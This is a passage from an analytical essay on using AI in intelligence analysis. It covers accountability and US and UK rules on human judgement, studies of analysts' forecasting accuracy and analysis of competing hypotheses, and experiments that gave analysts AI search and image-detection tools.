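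Software can do some of this. It can answer the minister's question, although its account of its own reasoning may be unreliable. Engineers can sometimes correct its faults more dependably than a manager can correct a person's habits. But software has nothing to lose, so punishing it would be pointless. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the result a "responsibility gap", because if a learning machine does something that its makers and users could neither predict nor control, it seems unfair to hold any of them responsible.

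Accountability alone doesn't require an analyst to reach each conclusion. The head of a hospital laboratory answers for thousands of blood tests carried out by a machine, and the head of an intelligence agency could answer for software in the same way, by showing that the agency had tested and monitored it. Supporters of having an analyst make every final judgement must also argue that the decision-maker needs to be able to question someone who knows the grounds for each particular conclusion. That argument is convincing for a single assessment that could start a war, but much less so for sorting thousands of customs declarations, where a known error rate may be the best account anyone can give.

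### What a signature needs behind it

An analyst who signs a conclusion can answer for it only if they had access to the sources, enough time and the authority to disagree.

Access means being able to read the original records, not just a summary of them. In the trading company example, the analyst also needs to see that software merged two records into a single entry for Victor Lanz, and how likely it rated the match to be correct. Otherwise the analyst would be repeating a conclusion to a minister without being able to explain it.

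Reading the sixty documents behind the summary at two minutes each takes two hours, so an analyst can check four such summaries in an eight-hour day. If a manager expects forty signatures a day, the analyst has twelve minutes for each summary and can read about six of its sixty documents.

Authority to disagree means that the analyst can change or hold back the conclusion without suffering for it. An agency can undermine this authority without forbidding disagreement. If analysts must write a page of justification to reject the software's answer but can accept it with one click, they will probably accept some answers they don't believe.

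Without these conditions, investigators can learn from a signature whom to blame, but the decision-maker has no one who can defend the judgement. Sarah Sterz and colleagues take a similar view of human oversight in general. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), they argue that an effective overseer needs the power to affect what happens, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions.

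### American rules for analysis

The main American rule for analysis is Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). According to ODNI's web page *IC Analytic Standards*, the Director of National Intelligence approved the directive again in June 2023. A technical amendment requires agencies to train their analysts in the standards every year.

The directive applies to the analytic products of all American intelligence agencies. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain their uncertainty, consider other plausible explanations and say when a judgement has changed. They must also keep the underlying information separate from their assumptions and judgements. This last duty is harder when a platform's software has merged records, because a statement such as "Lanz directs both firms" then looks like a fact from a register but is partly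 an inference.

Some of the rules prescribe wording. An analyst who puts the probability of an event at 55 to 80% must call it "likely" or "probable", and must not state that likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence. A language model could follow such rules quite easily, so a correctly worded assessment is little evidence that an analyst thought it through.

The directive does not mention AI. ODNI assumes that an analyst reaches the judgement, for instance by requiring products to explain the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. But the text does not forbid an analyst from adopting a machine's entire draft if the result meets the standards.

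It also supports some conditions for a meaningful signature better than others. Analysts can take concerns about bias or poor tradecraft to an ombuds, an independent official at ODNI, after exhausting their own agency's procedures or if they believe those procedures won't keep the matter confidential. This gives them some protection when they disagree, and the protection might extend to analysts who are pressed to accept machine drafts. No clause guarantees them time, though, and the standard on timeliness adds pressure to finish quickly, since analysis must arrive early enough for its readers to act on it.

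In July 2020, ODNI released six principles for AI ethics and a companion framework, according to C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020). In ODNI's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, the agencies promise accountability for AI and its outcomes, and "tempering technological guidance with the application of human judgment", especially where an action could deprive people of constitutional rights. These principles cover analysis, but an analyst could meet the promise of human judgment by only glancing at a machine's conclusion. The principles are also fairly weak as rules. MeriTalk's *ODNI Released AI Principles Framework for IC* quotes ODNI as saying that they set out "general norms" and do not override existing law or policy, and ODNI calls its *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for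 the Intelligence Community* "not a checklist". A copy of the principles is on an archived website that ODNI no longer updates, but that alone does not mean ODNI has withdrawn them.

In 2024, a framework accompanying President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 set a more specific rule. It prohibited agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without sufficient warning to readers. Even this rule required only labelling, so an agency could still circulate a machine's conclusion if it clearly identified it as one.

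### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump replaced Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026, which presumably ended the labelling rule too. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers both military and intelligence work and orders the agencies to adopt AI faster. Commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. An analyst's mistake about a missile programme would not usually breach any of these obligations.

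No clause in the memorandum's public text requires a person to reach an analytic judgement. Its version of accountability is closer to that of the laboratory head, who answers for how the organisation uses its machines. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the campaign group EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. That criticism concerns civil liberties more than the accuracy of intelligence, but the two overlap when a mistaken assessment names a particular person.

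More detailed rules may follow. The White House gave officials 90 days to write a policy on governing AI in national security systems and 120 days to submit standard methods for testing that AI. It also ordered a classified annex. Any of these documents could give analysts a duty that the public text does not.

### Rules for the use of force

The best-known American rule about human judgement, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It excludes unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon system, so it does not apply to intelligence analysis software, such as a tool that helps an analyst assess the trading company.

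The requirements for weapons are quite demanding. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as certain defences against incoming attacks. Developers must test them realistically against adversaries who take countermeasures. Operators must have controls they can readily understand, including clear procedures for switching functions off. But the Pentagon left "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined, as the Arms Control Association points out. Outsiders can't easily work out the phrase's meaning from practice either, because the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

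The boundary between analysis and force is also less clear than the directive implies. Software may find a building, identify it as a headquarters and recommend an attack before a weapon is involved. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that this whole chain of software should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. In a letter about the coming revision of the directive, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how it would prevent friendly fire, and his question covered targeting recommendations as well as weapons. Extending the directive to such software would bring some intelligence platforms under its testing rules.

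The June memorandum set a deadline of 3 September 2026 for that revision and ordered annual reviews afterwards. The revision was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) called for updated definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. There is no clear public sign that a new version had appeared by December, so the January 2023 wording is the latest known.

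Military doctrine has meanwhile moved towards a smaller role for people. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting principles, which are not public but which Bloomberg reviewed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the principles describe a future shift from current practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true, since the principles describe future systems, but someone who monitors an action already under way has less time and probably less authority than someone who must start it.

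Evidence on how closely the Pentagon follows its own guidance is limited. In 2021 it issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, including monitoring after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors questioned ten officials from different AI projects, some of which identify targets or process surveillance. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The survey also measured compliance, so it cannot show whether the projects that followed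 the tenets made fewer mistakes.

### British policy

Britain also has separate rules for analysis and for force. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, based in the Cabinet Office, sets common standards for analysts across government and a "probability yardstick" that gives words such as "likely" a numerical range. Like Directive 203, these standards mainly regulate how analysts reason and express their conclusions.

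The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) covers all military AI, including tools for analysts. It requires the armed forces to establish clear human responsibility for AI-enabled systems and to define how people will control them. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, it requires "context-appropriate human involvement". People can provide this by setting limits in advance, without having to approve each attack. The ministry's directive JSP 936, published in November 2024, turned the general principles into duties, for instance by requiring defence organisations to have senior officers responsible for AI.

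The Data Protection Act 2018 comes closer to a legal duty to involve a person. It restricts the intelligence services from relying on automated processing alone to take decisions that significantly affect someone, but it has exceptions, including one for national security. Because the restriction applies to decisions, an official who reads a machine-written assessment before acting might satisfy it even if no analyst had examined the evidence.

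### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has warned that keeping a person in an automated system can make accountability worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame instead of the organisation and its technology, even if the operator had little control over what the system did.

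One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but the operators believed it had closed because of a light on the control panel, which showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. She argues that accounts of the accident blame the operators too much. An analyst who trusts a screen that reports a single Victor Lanz is in a similar position if the report means only that two records passed a threshold. Her cases show how blame can be misplaced, but not how often this happens.

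In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green questions whether people can provide the oversight these policies require. He examined 41 of them. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep discretion, and some call for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green argues that the evidence, including experiments on automation bias, mostly contradicts this assumption. He adds that the policies can do harm, because the promise of a human check makes officials and the public more willing to accept an algorithm they should have rejected.

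Most of Green's evidence comes from courts, welfare offices and other civilian settings, so it may not apply to trained intelligence analysts. But the American and British rules offer little evidence that it doesn't apply to them. Directive 203 sets duties for analysts but does not address whether they can fulfil them when software has chosen the evidence. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and to show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency adopted the algorithm.

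### Designing and testing oversight

Defenders of oversight can accept much of this and reply that an organisation can design the reviewer's job and measure how well people do it. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener notices them.

An intelligence agency could plant errors in the same way, such as a false merge or a summary that leaves out the invoice for the low-grade sensors, and remove them before anything reached a reader. Suppose analysts catch 20 of 50 planted errors. Their true catch rate is then probably between about 28% and 54%. If they also overturn 5% of right answers, then by the earlier formula any rate in that range is high enough for the check to help software that is 80% accurate, but too low for it to help software that is 95% accurate.

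Testers can plant only the kinds of error they think of, and a foreign service's deception may be much harder to spot. The results will also be too optimistic if analysts know they are being tested and read more carefully than usual.

Accountability should be tested separately from error detection, because an analyst might catch errors and still be unable to explain the conclusions they accept. A reviewer could pick signed assessments at random and ask the analyst to explain, without the software's help, which records the conclusion depends on and what would change it. Repeating this at different workloads would show roughly how many assessments an analyst can sign in a day and still defend.

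Such tests would also help with the problem Elish describes. If an agency knows that its analysts can defend ten assessments a day but its managers demand forty, an investigator has good reason to look beyond the person who signed an assessment that proved wrong.

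## How accurate analysts are, with and without structured methods

An agency can't tell whether software improves its analysts' conclusions unless it knows how accurate they are without it. Mandel and Irwin point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021) that most agencies don't track this. American agencies have no systematic scores either. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser reject the common defence that scoring would be impossible or unwise. They add that without scores, nobody can tell whether the agencies' well-known failures are typical. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, describe colleagues who would rather judge analysis by critical review. Such a review can catch poor arguments, but a report can be well argued and still reach the wrong conclusion.

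### Six years of Canadian forecasts

The best-known exception is a Canadian division of analysts covering the Middle East and Africa, which Alan Barnes ran in the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister. He gave the analysts a fixed list of probability terms, in which "very unlikely" meant 10% and "almost certain" meant 90%. They recorded the numbers, but their readers saw only the words. Barnes and David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, later checked 1,514 forecasts against what had happened and published the scores in 2014. A public dataset, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, lists the probability, outcome and Brier score of each forecast.

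Mandel reported in the magazine Policy Options that, excluding a small number of 50-50 forecasts, 94% of the forecasts gave a probability above 50% to events that happened or below 50% to events that didn't. The forecasts were also well calibrated and discriminated very well between events that happened and events that didn't.

An invented example shows how the two qualities differ. An analyst gives 80 events a probability of 10% and another 20 events a probability of 80%. Four of the first group happen and sixteen of the second. The analyst's Brier score is 0.072, which breaks down like this:

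Brier score = variance of outcomes + calibration error − discrimination

0.072 = 0.160 + 0.002 − 0.090

The analyst would have scored 0.160 by giving all 100 events the overall rate of 20%. The small calibration error comes from the first group, where the analyst said 10% and only 5% of the events happened. Almost all the improvement comes from discrimination, because the analyst put most of the events into the right group. Someone could correct the 10% to 5% afterwards, but that would not help an analyst work out which events belong in which group.

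The Canadian analysts' calibration errors were mostly errors of underconfidence, meaning that they stated more doubt than their record justified. Their underconfidence was worse on harder questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel attributes this to the pressure on analysts to avoid serious mistakes, which seems plausible, although the scores alone can't confirm it. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

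### Whether the questions were easy

The Canadian forecasts were much better than Philip Tetlock's earlier research on political experts would suggest. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) replied that the two sets of forecasts were hard to compare. Tetlock's experts often looked five years ahead or more, while 96% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year and 59% less than six months. More than half of the Canadian forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which means the analysts were nearly certain and right.

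In Barnes and Mandel's study, raters classed 55% of the questions as harder. But they did so afterwards, when knowing the outcome may have made a question look easier or harder. Tetlock and Mellers also ask what the "harder" questions were being compared with. However, they report that the best teams in a large American forecasting tournament had Brier scores close to those of the Canadian analysts over similar periods.

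Analysts can achieve high discrimination by expecting every situation to continue, though not by giving every event the same low probability. An analyst who always gave 90% to "the government will stay in power" and 10% to "there will be a coup" would discriminate very well in most years without knowing much about any country. The Brier score also doesn't measure how much the rare failure mattered, because a missed war and a false alarm count as equally bad.

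In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined 3,622 forecasts and again found good calibration, good discrimination and underconfidence. They also found that key judgements, the main conclusions of a report, were as accurate as the other forecasts. This counts against the idea that trivial forecasts had inflated the scores, although an important judgement can still be easy to forecast.

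A more basic limit is that the researchers could code only 2,013 of those forecasts. The remaining 44% have no score, and vague forecasts may well be less accurate than clear ones. The Canadian results therefore show that analysts can forecast well over a few months when their manager makes them commit to a number, but not how accurate analysts usually are. The results are also about future events, whereas the question about the trading company is about what it is already doing and hiding.

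### American reports against a prediction market

American analysts rarely attach numbers to their forecasts, so anyone scoring the forecasts must first turn words into probabilities. Stastny and Lehner tried this in a 2018 study, drawing 99 questions from 41 well-regarded intelligence reports. Of these questions, 28 kept the reports' vague wording. Five experienced analysts read the reports and estimated the probability that each report implied. Meanwhile, analysts on a classified prediction market bet points on the same questions, and the market price served as the group's probability.

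On average, the market was 30 percentage points away from the outcome and the reports were 42 points away. Market participants had later news, but when the readers adjusted their estimates for current events, the reports were still 39 points away. The market's lead was also no larger on questions with a longer delay. As the readers understood them, the reports also exaggerated the chance that events would happen. The readers took the reports to give 24 events a probability of around 70%, but only eight of them occurred.

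The study's weak point is how it converted reports into numbers. Some questions had only one reader, and on 22 of the 83 questions with at least two, the readers' estimates differed by 50 points or more. Mandel reanalysed the data in 2019 and found that the forecasts readers had written down before opening each report correlated fairly strongly (0.52) with what they then took the report to mean. Those forecasts were also more accurate than their readings of the reports (Brier scores of 0.19 and 0.25 respectively), and about as accurate as the market. The study may therefore have measured how hard it is to extract a number from a report more than how accurate the report's writers were.

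That difficulty matters in itself, because a minister who reads the same report also has to guess what it means. But the study cannot show whether the market was more accurate than the analysts who wrote the reports would have been if they had stated their own probabilities. Market participants also chose their questions, updated their answers and learned their scores, so even a clear advantage for the market would not have shown that pooling opinions caused it.

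In 37 cases, the five analysts read a report and then moved their own forecast in the opposite direction to the one it implied. The new forecast was more accurate in 32 of them. Overall, reading the reports didn't make their forecasts significantly more accurate. The 37 cases are few, and Stastny and Lehner picked them out afterwards, but they suggest that a skilled reader can use the evidence in a report while rejecting its conclusion.

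### The claim that outsiders beat analysts with secrets

IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research funding body, paid for the tournament that Tetlock and Mellers mention. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers from outside the agencies and won. In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a slightly different version, in which the project beat a prediction market of professional analysts by 25 or 30%.

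The second version is closer to the data. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, say the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the classified market on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. They concede that they have no data comparing individual top forecasters with individual analysts. It is also unclear where Ignatius got his figure, because fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when he wrote.

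The winning method combined forecasts from many ordinary volunteers and a smaller number of top performers. It gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 100%. The analysts' forecasts were combined through a prediction market instead. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review posted under online names, points out that when the volunteers also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

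The 34.7% therefore reflects the quality of both the forecasters and the arithmetic, and much of it probably comes from the arithmetic. The two markets nearly tied, so secret information gave the analysts no obvious advantage. But the questions had to have answers that would become public, and secrets may matter less for those than for a question about hidden shipments. The analysts could also bet on subjects outside their speciality, so the result is weak evidence of how well experts do in their own field.

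### How analysis of competing hypotheses works

Agencies have put more effort into teaching analysts how to reason than into measuring their accuracy. A structured analytic technique is a set procedure for reasoning about evidence, meant to reduce bias and make the reasoning visible. American law has required such techniques since 2004, following the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst scores each item of evidence against several hypotheses and prefers the one that the evidence contradicts least.

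Suppose the trading company could be buying for the missile programme, trading honestly, or smuggling ordinary goods to avoid import duty. The analyst lists the evidence, then takes each item in turn and rates it against all three explanations, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).

| Evidence | Missile programme | Honest trade | Avoiding duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| False description on a customs form | +2 | −2 | +2 |
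| Address shared with a military supplier | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensors too low in grade for a missile | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| Order for machine tools that few civilian firms use | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum of the negative ratings | −2 | −3 | −1 |

The analyst next removes any evidence that fits all the hypotheses equally well, then adds up the negative ratings and ignores the positive ones. Avoiding duty comes out as the most likely explanation because its total is closest to zero. The analyst then checks how much this result depends on a few ratings. Here it depends on them heavily, because changing the machine tools rating under "avoiding duty" from −1 to −2 would tie it with the missile programme. The analyst then reports the conclusion and lists future signs that would support or undermine it.

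Heuer left positive ratings out of the ACH ranking to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite theory, but those ratings contain information. Suppose the shared address is six times as likely if the company works for the missile programme as if it is avoiding duty, and the machine tools are five times as likely. The low-grade sensors are a sixth as likely, and the false customs form is equally likely under both explanations. Multiplying these ratios (6 × 5 × 1/6 × 1) gives 5, so the evidence favours the missile programme by five to one, whereas ACH ranked avoiding duty first.

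ACH also leaves out how common each explanation is to begin with. If companies avoiding duty outnumber missile buyers by twenty to one, this company is still four times as likely to be avoiding duty as to be a missile buyer. ACH would then have led to the right explanation, but only because its two omissions happened to cancel out. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) warn that ACH will depart from the correct calculation in some conditions, such as when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others.

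### Tests of ACH

Very few experiments have tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), although official handbooks praise it, and most of those measured bias instead of accuracy. Lehner and colleagues (2008) gave 24 professionals, half of them with experience of intelligence analysis, a complex case with several possible causes. ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for a view one already holds, among the people without that experience but not among the analysts. Martha Whitesmith, a researcher with a background in British intelligence, later found that ACH did not significantly reduce either confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which evidence arrives. A less biased analyst isn't necessarily more accurate, so neither study directly shows whether ACH improves accuracy.

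Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami measured analysts' accuracy in an experiment published in 2018. They randomly divided fifty British intelligence analysts into two groups of 25. One group had just been trained in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) and had to use it, while the other had not yet been trained and could work as it liked. The analysts were fairly new, with 14 months' experience on average.

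Participants had to judge which of four invented tribes a detained man belonged to. The researchers told them how large each tribe was and how common twelve characteristics were in each, such as speaking a certain language or having a job. Participants were also told which of these characteristics the man had. From this information, the researchers calculated the correct probabilities that he belonged to each tribe as 8, 15, 46 and 31%.

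| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error per tribe | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between rated and real usefulness of the clues | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The ACH group was much better at recognising which clues were useful, but its probabilities were no more accurate. Mandel and colleagues suspect that ACH makes people concentrate on each clue in turn and then gives them a poor rule for combining the clues. If so, a platform that only improves how analysts weigh individual records may leave their conclusions as inaccurate as before.

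The results are compatible with anything from ACH lowering the average error by about 2 points to ACH raising it by 11. They make a large benefit on this kind of task unlikely, but don't prove that ACH does harm. Supporters can fairly object that real cases don't come with exact percentages and guaranteed honest answers. ACH may also help more when analysts have to think of the hypotheses themselves, whereas this task supplied them. The researchers reply that they see no reason why a method that fails on a tidy problem would succeed on a messy one. Their "correct" answers also assume that the clues are independent of one another within each tribe, so the errors measure distance from a calculated answer, not from a known fact about the man.

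Dhami and her co-authors examined the written work of fifty analysts on the same task. Those trained in ACH had not followed all of its steps, and the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed. The study re-examined one experiment, so it shouldn't count as a replication. It leaves open whether ACH would work better if analysts applied it fully, though an agency can benefit only from the version its analysts actually use. No larger trial with working analysts seems to have followed by autumn 2026.

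ACH may still be worth using for other reasons. A completed matrix shows a reviewer which evidence the analyst considered and which alternatives they rejected, and that helps the analyst answer for the conclusion.

### Averaging and adjusting judgements

The researchers also tried to improve the fifty analysts' answers arithmetically afterwards. They first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%. If an analyst said 20, 30, 40 and 30%, the total is 120%, and taking 5 points off each gives 15, 25, 35 and 25%. This adjustment reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all fifty analysts reduced it to 9, 61% below the original. Averaging in groups of three gave most of the benefit.

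These gains are less impressive than they look. Someone who ignored all the clues and gave each tribe 25% would have had an average error of 13.5 points, lower than the typical analyst's even after the first correction. Random numbers also became more accurate when the researchers corrected and averaged them, because averaging pulls extreme answers towards the middle. But averaging steadily improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes and didn't improve the random rankings, so the group must have had some real information that was hard to see in any one person's answer.

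The average of the analysts' forecasts always has a Brier score at least as good as the analysts' average score, because it avoids the penalty for variance that an inconsistent analyst incurs. It can still be worse than the best analyst's forecast, but an agency seldom knows beforehand which analyst will be best.

Adjusting for underconfidence is riskier. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 70% into about 84%. This improves the expected Brier score only if events that the group puts at 70% happen more than about 77% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. Mandel and Barnes showed that a similar correction would have removed much of the Canadian analysts' miscalibration. But it would have worsened the forecasts in the American reports that Stastny and Lehner's readers took to mean 70%, because only a third of those events occurred. An agency therefore needs a scored record of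 its own forecasts to choose a correction, and should test the correction on forecasts that it did not use to design it.

*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticises agencies for training analysts to avoid overconfidence while virtually ignoring underconfidence and random inconsistency. Analysts who are already too cautious may respond by expressing even more doubt, which makes their reports less useful. Training people to work with probabilities can help. According to *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), a module lasting less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over four years of the IARPA tournaments. Most participants were volunteers, so working analysts might gain less, or might not keep using what they had learned.

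Between 2010 and 2020, American agencies sponsored both the classified prediction market and an algorithm for combining individual forecasts, but Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report that the agencies struggled to use either systematically in their analysis. Part of the difficulty may be that a combined forecast has no single author. If three analysts say 60, 70 and 80% and a formula turns their average into 84%, none of them gave that figure, so it is unclear who should be accountable for it.

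## Experiments that gave analysts better software

An agency can average forecasts after its analysts have finished work, but software changes what they read and how they work. Testing it therefore means giving it to some people but not others and scoring what both groups produce. Researchers have published rather few experiments of this kind, and many of the participants were students. The evidence that software helps is strongest for tasks that require people to find something.

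### Missile sites in satellite images

A search for missile sites is unusually easy to score, because a site is either in a photograph or it isn't. Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, compared two ways of searching about 94,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. Three undergraduates, each with hundreds of hours' experience of studying satellite images, searched the area by eye. The researchers also trained a neural network on images of 94 sites elsewhere in China and used it to produce a ranked list of about 2,100 possible sites. Four novices then went through the list on a screen, accepting or rejecting each candidate, as did two people with more experience.

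| | By eye | Novices with the list | Experienced people with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average working time | 60 hours | 42 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Share of the 16 sites found | 85.4% | 85.9% | 93.8% |
| Share of reported sites that were real | 95.2% | 94.8% | 100% |

The researchers call the novices' search about 81 times faster, which is right for human working time after adjusting for the slightly smaller area the network covered. But the network also took about 13 hours to process the images, and preparing its training data and training it had taken another 23. Even with an already trained network, the answer would have taken nearly 14 hours instead of about 57. The software therefore helps an agency with too few analysts much more than one that needs answers quickly.

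The averages were nearly equal, but the two methods led to different mistakes. Everyone who used the list missed the same site. The network had detected it with 99.999% confidence, but a later step discarded isolated detections, so no reviewer saw it. All three people who searched by eye found that site, but each missed at least one of the four sites in another part of the area, where the novices with the list found all four.

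The reviewers were also essential, because only 15 of the 2,079 candidates were real. The four novices together accepted only three false ones. A stricter setting would have shortened the list, so these figures are not a fair measure of the network alone, but the reviewers clearly improved on the list they received. Their results also varied a good deal. One novice found only 11 of the 16 sites, after rejecting four real ones that the network had flagged.

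The experiment involved only nine people, and the researchers chose them for their level of experience instead of assigning them at random. One of the two experienced reviewers was a co-author who had prepared the briefing on what missile sites look like. The network did identify a site facing Taiwan whose semicircular layout differed from that of every other Chinese site in the researchers' collection, but deliberate camouflage would be a harder test.

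### Fifty articles about a gas attack

Analysts more often have to answer questions from documents. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) tested deepCOM, a tool built mainly on a language model. They analysed the results of 29 active-duty German soldiers, aged 20 to 33, who were taking a master's course in intelligence and security.

The students had to brief a military leader on the poison gas attack that killed at least 86 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. The American, British, French and German governments said that the Syrian air force had dropped the gas. Syria, Russia and Iran said that the air force had bombed a store or factory where insurgents kept the gas. Everyone worked from the same fifty news articles. About a third were directly useful, another third mentioned the attack only in passing,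 and the rest were about something else. All fifty contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so a search for those words could not separate the useful articles from the others.

Nitzl and colleagues gave 14 of the students, chosen at random, three AI functions: a search that answered typed questions and cited its sources, a summary of each article, and tags for the people, places, organisations and times in it. The other 15 used the same screen with an ordinary keyword search, no tags, and the opening words of each paragraph in place of a summary. Both groups had 25 minutes to answer 21 questions in a few words each, citing at least one source for each answer. They then had five minutes to judge how likely each of a series of statements was.

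The table shows the average points for the 21 questions. The second and third rows add up the published averages for each kind of task.

| | With AI functions | With keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 18.2 | 11.5 |
| Largely factual questions | 12.5 | 7.4 |
| More complex, argumentative questions | 5.7 | 4.1 |

A difference as large as the one in the first row would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007). About three-quarters of the difference came from factual questions, with answers such as "insurgents" or "cruise missiles". None of the three blocks of complex questions showed a statistically significant gain. Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the AI functions help less as complexity and ambiguity increase.

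That may be true, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The researchers first sorted the tasks by how significant the gain was and then looked for what each group of tasks had in common. Two of the three complex blocks also came near the end, when both groups were running out of time. On those two blocks, the students with AI scored about 70% more than the others on average, but individual scores varied so much that the gain could easily be due to chance. Only the complex block near the beginning showed little gain, with 2.5 points for the students with AI against 2.2 for the others. The results therefore give good reason to think the tool helped with simple questions, but leave open how much it helped with hard ones.

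In the second part, the students rated each statement on a five-step scale from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely". On average, the ratings of students with AI were about 18% closer to those of experienced analysts than the ratings of students without it, a difference that was only just statistically significant. One statement suggested that the gas was something other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two. Almost all the experts thought this highly unlikely, and most students with AI agreed. Students without AI rated it "unlikely" on average.

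The students who gave better answers expressed about as much confidence in their judgements as the other group, and both groups expressed less than the experts did. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that the students knew they had not had time to look at every source, which seems a reasonable explanation.

### Experts as the answer key

The researchers took their ground truth from seven experienced military analysts, who read the same fifty articles using the ordinary keyword search. They had no time limit and took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average. A student's score therefore measures how much of the experts' work the student could reproduce in half an hour. Students earned nothing for noticing something that all seven experts had missed, and could earn a point for repeating an expert's mistake. Similarly, a probability closer to the experts' is more accurate only if the experts were right.

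This is a sensible way to mark short factual questions, because seven careful readers are unlikely to misreport which missiles the articles mention. It is less convincing for questions about an attack that governments explained in opposite ways, since experts with the same training may share assumptions.

The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the study had 29 participants. The published averages and spreads are compatible with a true advantage anywhere from about 2 to 12 points. Across that range, the tool could be a modest convenience or could roughly double what a student can answer in the time.

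Nitzl and colleagues conclude more than their data support when they compare the experts' time with the students' thirty minutes and infer that AI can save time. The students with keyword search also took thirty minutes, because everyone had to stop then. The experiment measured how much people got right in a fixed time. To measure speed, the researchers would have had to let both groups work until they reached the same standard.

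The experiment also did not test DeepCOM without the students. DeepCOM answers questions directly, so the researchers could have entered all 21 questions and marked its answers. Without that score, readers cannot tell whether the students improved on the tool's answers or mostly passed them on.

Two of the questions were tricks. One asked which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, and the right answer was none. The other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas, but the articles contained none. The AI search answered both wrongly because it always found some passage that looked like a reply. A student who knew the articles could have corrected it, but one in a hurry might have copied it. Newer language models may be better at reporting that their sources contain no answer, but an agency would need to test that with its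 own trick questions.

One of the four authors worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, although the paper declares no commercial relationship that could be a conflict of interest. Both this link and the use of students as participants make an independent repetition more valuable, though the link does not make the results wrong. Nitzl and colleagues expect experienced analysts to see even more value in such tools than students do. The opposite is at least as plausible, since an experienced analyst may already know which articles to open. The study cannot show which is right, because its seven experts never used the AI functions.

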